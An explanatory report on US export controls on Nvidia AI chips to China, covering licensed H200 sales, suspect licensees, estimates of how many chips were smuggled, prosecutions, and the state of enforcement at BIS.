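By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Another source said several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. The Information, a technology publication, had reported in July that China might let in fewer than 200,000 in total for training models and wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for running them.

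Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with a stockpile that size. It reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers the whole Hopper generation, not just the H200. Even if all the sales were H200s, they would amount to only about 105,000 chips at Hao Global's average price. China accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the previous quarter, so sales over the two quarters probably totaled no more than 150,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the sources may have overstated the number.

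US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the stockpiled chips were licensed, their export is already complete, and selling them from the warehouse to an unapproved company would be an in-country transfer. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had moved through intermediaries and indirect routes, but Reuters doesn't connect those chips to the Hong Kong stockpile.

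Nvidia told investors on November 17 that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

### New Matrix's empty office

BIS also approved companies that would assemble the chips into servers for others. One was New Matrix, a Beijing company less than a year old at the time. New York Times reporters looked for the company in a story that The Business Times reprinted as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

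At the time of the approval, New Matrix's registered address was a compound on the edge of Beijing that thousands of companies use for registration. In the fall of 2026 it changed its address to an office in an industrial park, where the reporters found a bare room with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of it.

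Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity fund, and its founder, Li Bin. BIS put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024 for helping the Chinese government acquire companies with sensitive chip technology. Two analysts who studied the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund.

BIS replied that it checks all applications thoroughly, and Nvidia said the sales support American jobs, according to The Insider's Russian-language summary of *NYT* reporting. Mast said of New Matrix and Maginfra, "Both are fake companies." BIS had also approved Maginfra, which has apparent links to Inspur. Nvidia told The Hill that licensing had taken more than half a year and that the approvals carried strict conditions and limited volumes.

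In its May 2025 guidance, BIS tells sellers to check when a customer was incorporated and to be wary of virtual offices. New Matrix would have raised concerns on both points. An empty registered office doesn't prove that a company is fake, since a contractor could be assembling the servers elsewhere, and BIS may have seen a factory lease that the reporters did not.

The ties to Wise Road might not have broken the rule's conditions. The seller certifies that no Entity List party is involved, and New Matrix isn't on the list. BIS had suspended the Affiliates Rule two months before the H200 policy began, so even a subsidiary wholly owned by Wise Road would not automatically have counted as an Entity List party.

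### Do legal sales reduce smuggling?

In theory, licensed H200 sales could reduce smuggling. A Chinese company that can buy an H200 legally gets a warranty and technical support, and has no reason to pay a smuggler's markup. As smugglers lose customers, their prices fall and smuggling becomes less worth the risk of prison.

The policy's main defenders argue instead that sales keep China dependent on American technology, while bans strengthen its chipmakers. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* attributes this view to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that China was already pursuing self-reliance. Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200s suggests it doesn't want the dependence Huang describes.

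Critics reply that licenses let the same users get better chips more easily. Mast objects to selling millions of chips to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which he calls Chinese military companies (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026). Moolenaar (2025) warned that the chips were generations ahead of what China could make.

If legal sales were displacing smuggling, unofficial prices should have fallen. They rose steeply instead. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China by the end of October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. Prices for servers with the newer B300, which BIS does not license for China, rose even faster:

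| Date | Price in China | US price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan ($589,000) | About $500,000 |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | About $550,000 |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | A fifth to a sixth of the Chinese price |

The first two rows come mostly from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The dollar conversion for late 2025 is from Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The last row is from Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026). These are traders' prices, and nobody has published a record of what buyers paid.

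The rise doesn't refute the displacement theory, because few legal H200s had reached the mainland. Reuters' sources blamed the April increase on strong demand and the smuggling crackdown, particularly the Super Micro prosecution. They also said uncertainty about H200 exports had pushed up the price of the B300. If so, buyers see the two chips as partial substitutes, and a steady legal supply of H200s would take some customers from smugglers. This is the best evidence for the theory, though it comes from four unnamed people in the industry.

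The rewards for smuggling have grown. In late 2025, a B300 server sold for about $89,000 more in China than in the United States. By November 2026, the gap was as much as $2.8 million.

The small number of approved chips is the bigger problem for the theory. BIS approved 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips that Alibaba sought, and across all requests about 2.5 million chips remained unapproved. Even if every approved chip had been delivered, smugglers would still have had plenty of customers. The United States might have to sell China millions of chips to put them out of business. The smuggling cases involve far fewer chips. Tencent alone was approved to buy almost 70 times as many as Hao Global got into China, based on prosecutors' estimate.

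Legal sales also can't replace smuggling for buyers that BIS is supposed to refuse, such as military laboratories and blacklisted companies. They would still need a smuggler or a licensed buyer willing to share. If the aim is also to limit China's computing power, the policy makes little sense as a way to reduce smuggling. Its supporters have to justify it with Huang's argument about dependence or with the revenue from the sales.

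### How BIS can check a user inside China

The January rule lets BIS confirm sellers' certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". That gives BIS broad authority over Nvidia and AMD, but it still needs the cooperation of China's Ministry of Commerce to inspect buyers in China. In October 2022, BIS adopted a policy to pressure governments that block such inspections. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which restricts trade with parties it has been unable to check. After another 60 days, BIS would start the process of adding the company to the Entity List. The threat is serious for a company like Tencent, but carrying it out could upset the trade truce.

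Even if an inspector found all 75,000 of a buyer's chips in the right building, a military contractor could still be using some of them over the internet. To detect that, BIS would need the data center's customer records and access logs, which Chinese law could bar the company from sharing or its managers could be afraid to share. Estimating the chips' location from signal delay would not detect remote use either.

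The 2026 BIS budget includes at least $10 million to enforce end-use and end-user restrictions on 3A090 chips and related technology (Mayer Brown, 2026). That is about $11 for each chip approved by May, and the money must also cover smuggling cases.

BIS can check buyers most easily before it grants a license. Chinese corporate databases showed New Matrix's shared address, its age and its owners' connections, and a local employee could have visited the address in an afternoon. After approval, BIS could release the chips in batches. A buyer approved for 75,000 chips might get 10,000, then wait until BIS had inspected them and reviewed a sample of the access records. This would slow down honest buyers, but it would give them a reason to cooperate that the owner of a smuggled server doesn't have. That incentive would be weak while Beijing discouraged the purchases, and it would end once the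 last batch was released.

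## How many chips reached China and how many cases were caught

No government has published a count of the restricted chips that reached China. The most detailed outside estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. In April 2026 it estimated that the total through the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured by its speed with 8-bit numbers. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so Epoch's estimate in actual chips is lower, at 466,000.

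Epoch calculated the total in two ways, by counting chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and by counting chips sold to buyers in China. The two counts should roughly agree because each smuggled chip goes through both steps.

### Adding up alleged diversions

For the first method, Epoch collected allegations from indictments and news investigations covering 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. These total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Megaspeed case (111,000) account for almost 90 percent of the H100-equivalent total.

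Epoch then discounts the allegations. Prosecutors traced only $510 million of Super Micro servers to China, but they also wrote that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went there. Epoch therefore assumes a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, it assumes between zero and 50,000 chips. It also reduces all the figures by about 20 percent to account for inaccurate reporting.

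The last step corrects for smuggling that nobody noticed:

estimated total = discounted allegations ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch runs this thousands of times with random values from each range, but the midpoints give a similar answer:

1. Three quarters of the Super Micro figure is about 106,000.
2. Half of the Megaspeed figure is about 55,000.
3. The other cases add about 30,000, for a total of 191,000.
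4. Taking off 20 percent leaves about 153,000.

| Assumed detection rate | Estimated total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,530,000 |
| 25 percent | 612,000 |
| 60 percent | 255,000 |
| 80 percent | 191,000 |

Epoch's own median estimate from this method is 530,000, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The table covers nearly the same range by changing only the detection rate.

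There is very little direct evidence for that rate. Epoch uses a median of about 25 percent, based partly on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, while a note gives 10 to 60. Epoch reasons that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether investigators find 10 percent of the chips or 50 percent.

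Dividing by the detection rate also magnifies errors in the big cases. At a 25 percent detection rate, each H100-equivalent left after the discounts adds four to the total. If Megaspeed turned out to have diverted nothing, the 612,000 in the table would fall to about 435,000.

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia, after visiting more warehouses, now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. But it also reports that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. The Super Micro case has been stronger since Willy Sun pleaded guilty in October, though his plea doesn't settle how many servers reached China.

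### Counting sellers inside China

Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so sellers can advertise and reporters can call them. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors offering the chips, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Many sellers had only dozens of chips, but one told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and different sellers may well be advertising the same chips.

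Some sellers were much larger. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited The Information's interviews with eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China in about three months, while the United States was blocking sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers. One seller, whose name translates as "Gate of the Era", accounted for almost $400 million and had been founded that February, according to the newspaper's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

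Epoch's second method multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The middle of ranges this lopsided is much closer to the low end, at about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips:

75 × 1,565 = about 117,000 chips

Epoch thinks that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find. Dividing those sellers' total by 0.82 gives about 143,000 chips for the year. This estimate depends most on sales per seller. The total before dividing by 0.82 would be about 15,000 chips if all 75 sellers sold at the bottom of the range, and 900,000 if they all sold at the top.

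Through 2025, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### The combined estimate

Epoch averages the simulated results of the two methods, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both sets of results include some very high values that pull the average up. Averaging also makes the combined range narrower than either original range. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because the methods aren't independent. Both use press reports about smugglers, and five cases appear on both of Epoch's lists.

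Epoch says 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's computing power. It also says the nearly 300,000 in its list equal a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources. Smuggled chips would then be 660,000 out of 1.86 million, or 35 percent. The share would be 19 percent at the low end of Epoch's range and 57 percent at the high end. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

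### How independent are the other estimates?

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 17,500 to 780,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates share much of their evidence, so they confirm each other less than they appear to. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes the CNAS figure for 2024 and adds its own simulation for 2025. Epoch follows CNAS's assumptions about sellers and their sales. Both also use the Super Micro case and the Financial Times report. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 before the Super Micro charges, and that case alone raised it by 30 percent.

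Most of the gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch's estimates comes from the mix of chips. Epoch thinks smugglers moved more B200s and B300s in 2025 than ChinaTalk does, and these chips count for more in H100-equivalents.

Trade statistics provide a better test. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. This analysis is also from Epoch, but it doesn't depend on indictments or on what sellers tell reporters. At Earthmade's price of $282,000 for an eight-chip server, $3 billion would buy about 85,000 chips.

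Some of the gap could have an innocent explanation. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they were sent. China could therefore count a Malaysian-made server shipped through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia counts it as an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also have held no restricted chips.

### Newer and larger claims

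More recent reports suggest that Epoch's median could be too low. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. Tom's Hardware calculated the number of GPUs in the headline itself, assuming that every chip is a B200 drawing 1,000 watts and counting no power for cooling or the rest of the server.

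At twice as much power per chip, 1.5 gigawatts would run 750,000 B200s or about 1.1 million H200s. That is between 1.1 million and 1.9 million H100-equivalents, near or above the top of Epoch's range. SemiAnalysis hasn't disclosed how many chips it counted, and its estimate may include 2026, so it isn't directly comparable with Epoch's.

Grunewald cites another report by The Information, in which two unnamed sources who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, said she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than the total number of chips on Epoch's list. It is unclear how many of the 240,000 Megaspeed bought.

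Even if the report is right, Epoch's total need not rise by 240,000. Epoch already assumes that most smuggling was still hidden in April 2026, and this case could be part of that hidden smuggling. A newly discovered case can mean that smuggling was larger than expected, or that investigators have found a larger share of it.

Physical finds are stronger evidence, though they involve few chips. In November 2026 the server builder Gigabyte used serial number tracking to link a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center to a customer in Malaysia. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the customer had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations. Gigabyte has asked the customer for an explanation.

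### Nvidia's changing answer

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. By October 2026, the company was instead disputing the scale of diversion. A spokesperson said that recent court cases involved "less than one half of one percent" of controlled products and called this "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

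That figure may be roughly right, but it is a poor guide to the total. Nvidia says that tens of millions of its chips are in service in approved countries. Half of one percent of 20 million is 100,000, which is about the number of chips Epoch lists in cases that have reached court. Nvidia's figure leaves out everything investigators haven't found. It also compares smuggled chips with Nvidia's worldwide business. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, but a third of China's.

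On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said he first suspected diversion "around 2025", according to IBTimes UK's *You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?* He blamed customers several sales down the chain, denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips, and said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed. But he said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after some inspections of its shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

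### Seventeen defendants

The Justice and Commerce departments said in November 2026 that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The six investigations are probably those of Hao Global, Super Micro, ALX Solutions, Janford Realtor, Earthmade and a failed order placed in the names of Thai companies. These cases have 16 individual defendants, and Hao Global would be the seventeenth defendant. Alan Hsu, his company and Sun have pleaded guilty.

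If all of Company-1's servers went to China, the Super Micro case would account for about a fifth of Epoch's median estimate. The other American cases together involve roughly 12,000 chips, less than 2 percent of that estimate.

Charges also come late. Earthmade's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, but agents didn't arrest its owner until October 2026. He wasn't on Epoch's list in April, so his chips were among the undetected chips Epoch was trying to estimate. The tally for 2025 will probably keep growing for years.

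Luck has played a large part in finding cases. An anonymous tip led agents to Hao Global's warehouse. In Taiwan, authorities investigating drug smuggling came across an alleged scheme to export 130 B300 servers. Prosecutors there have charged nine people and say that 74 of the servers reached China.

The two US departments also said that monetary penalties in export control cases were 18 times those under the Biden administration. They are presumably comparing something narrower than the totals under each president, because BIS collected $300 million from Seagate alone in 2023, and 18 times that would be $5.4 billion. The claim covers all export control cases, so it doesn't measure action against chip smugglers.

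### BIS's money and staff

CNAS put BIS's budget at $191 million in mid-2025, including about $55 million for enforcement, and estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS for 2026 and, as Avellar and Grunewald report, $450 million for 2027. The 2027 request is less than the value of the servers that prosecutors say left for China in a few weeks of the Super Micro scheme.

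More money won't quickly replace experienced people. Former officials told CBS that up to 50 skilled staff had left in 18 months, including BIS's main expert on chips. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* also reports that the bureau's second-ranking posts for enforcement and for export administration were vacant in November 2026.

Licensing has also slowed. In August 2025, Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* described thousands of stalled applications and quoted a US official who called the backlog the longest in more than thirty years. The Commerce Department replied that BIS would no longer "rubber-stamp" applications that raised serious security questions. BIS has since added a license requirement for five more countries.

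### The claim that officials blocked cases

In December 2026, four people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm told CBS that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had impeded investigations of Nvidia chip exports. One source said there had been 50 or 60 such cases and that they were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Jensen Huang and top lawyer Tim Teter. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* also reports that frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI. A former law enforcement official cited Super Micro as an example of a case that began at BIS.

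Lutnick's spokesman called the allegations of interference "completely false". Nvidia did not respond to CBS, and other Commerce officials had not replied when the story appeared. In 2025, BIS had responded to earlier complaints by saying that Kessler was "restoring integrity" to the bureau.

The sources are anonymous, and some may hold grudges against the people they accuse. At least one of their claims, repeated by CBS, is wrong. They say BIS added no companies to the Entity List for 18 months, but the Federal Register shows additions on October 9, 2025, about thirteen months before Megaspeed's listing. There was still a gap, and Bessent complained on the record about the delay over Megaspeed.

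The 17 defendants don't disprove the account, because criminal charges could continue while BIS's own cases stalled if investigators took their best cases to the FBI. BIS's files should show when agents opened each case, who closed it and why, and Congress can ask for them. Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. The committee has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

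### Judging the end-use rules by these numbers

Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips would be a serious failure of enforcement, but the rules could still be limiting China's supply. Nvidia and AMD sought licenses to send 3.4 million chips to China in about six months, seven times as many as Epoch thinks smugglers moved in two years. Buyers may have asked for more than they needed, expecting BIS to cut their orders. Prices are stronger evidence that smugglers can't easily meet the demand, because a B300 server costs five or six times as much in China as in the United States.

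Smuggling estimates also don't count buyers who switch to renting. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies use about 1 million H100-equivalents remotely, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. If smuggling had fallen in 2025, cheap rentals in Malaysia might have been the reason rather than better enforcement. If the Remote Access Rule sends some renters back to smugglers, the end-use rules will look less effective when judged by smuggling estimates, even if China's total computing power falls.

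The rules' successes are just as easy to miss. In the failed Thai case, buyers tried to order 600 servers with restricted chips. The Daily Signal reports that Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off federal agents, which is what the know-your-customer rules are supposed to achieve. Epoch rightly leaves the order out of its estimate because no chips reached China, but nobody knows how many other orders sellers quietly refused.

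The random checks that Avellar and Grunewald propose could also give BIS a much better estimate of smuggling. If BIS checked 1,000 chips chosen at random from all those shipped to Southeast Asia and found 30 missing, the best estimate of the missing share would be 3 percent, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Investigators would still have to find out which of the 30 had gone to China, but nobody would have to guess a detection rate. CNAS similarly argues that location checks built into chips would measure smuggling as well as help stop it.
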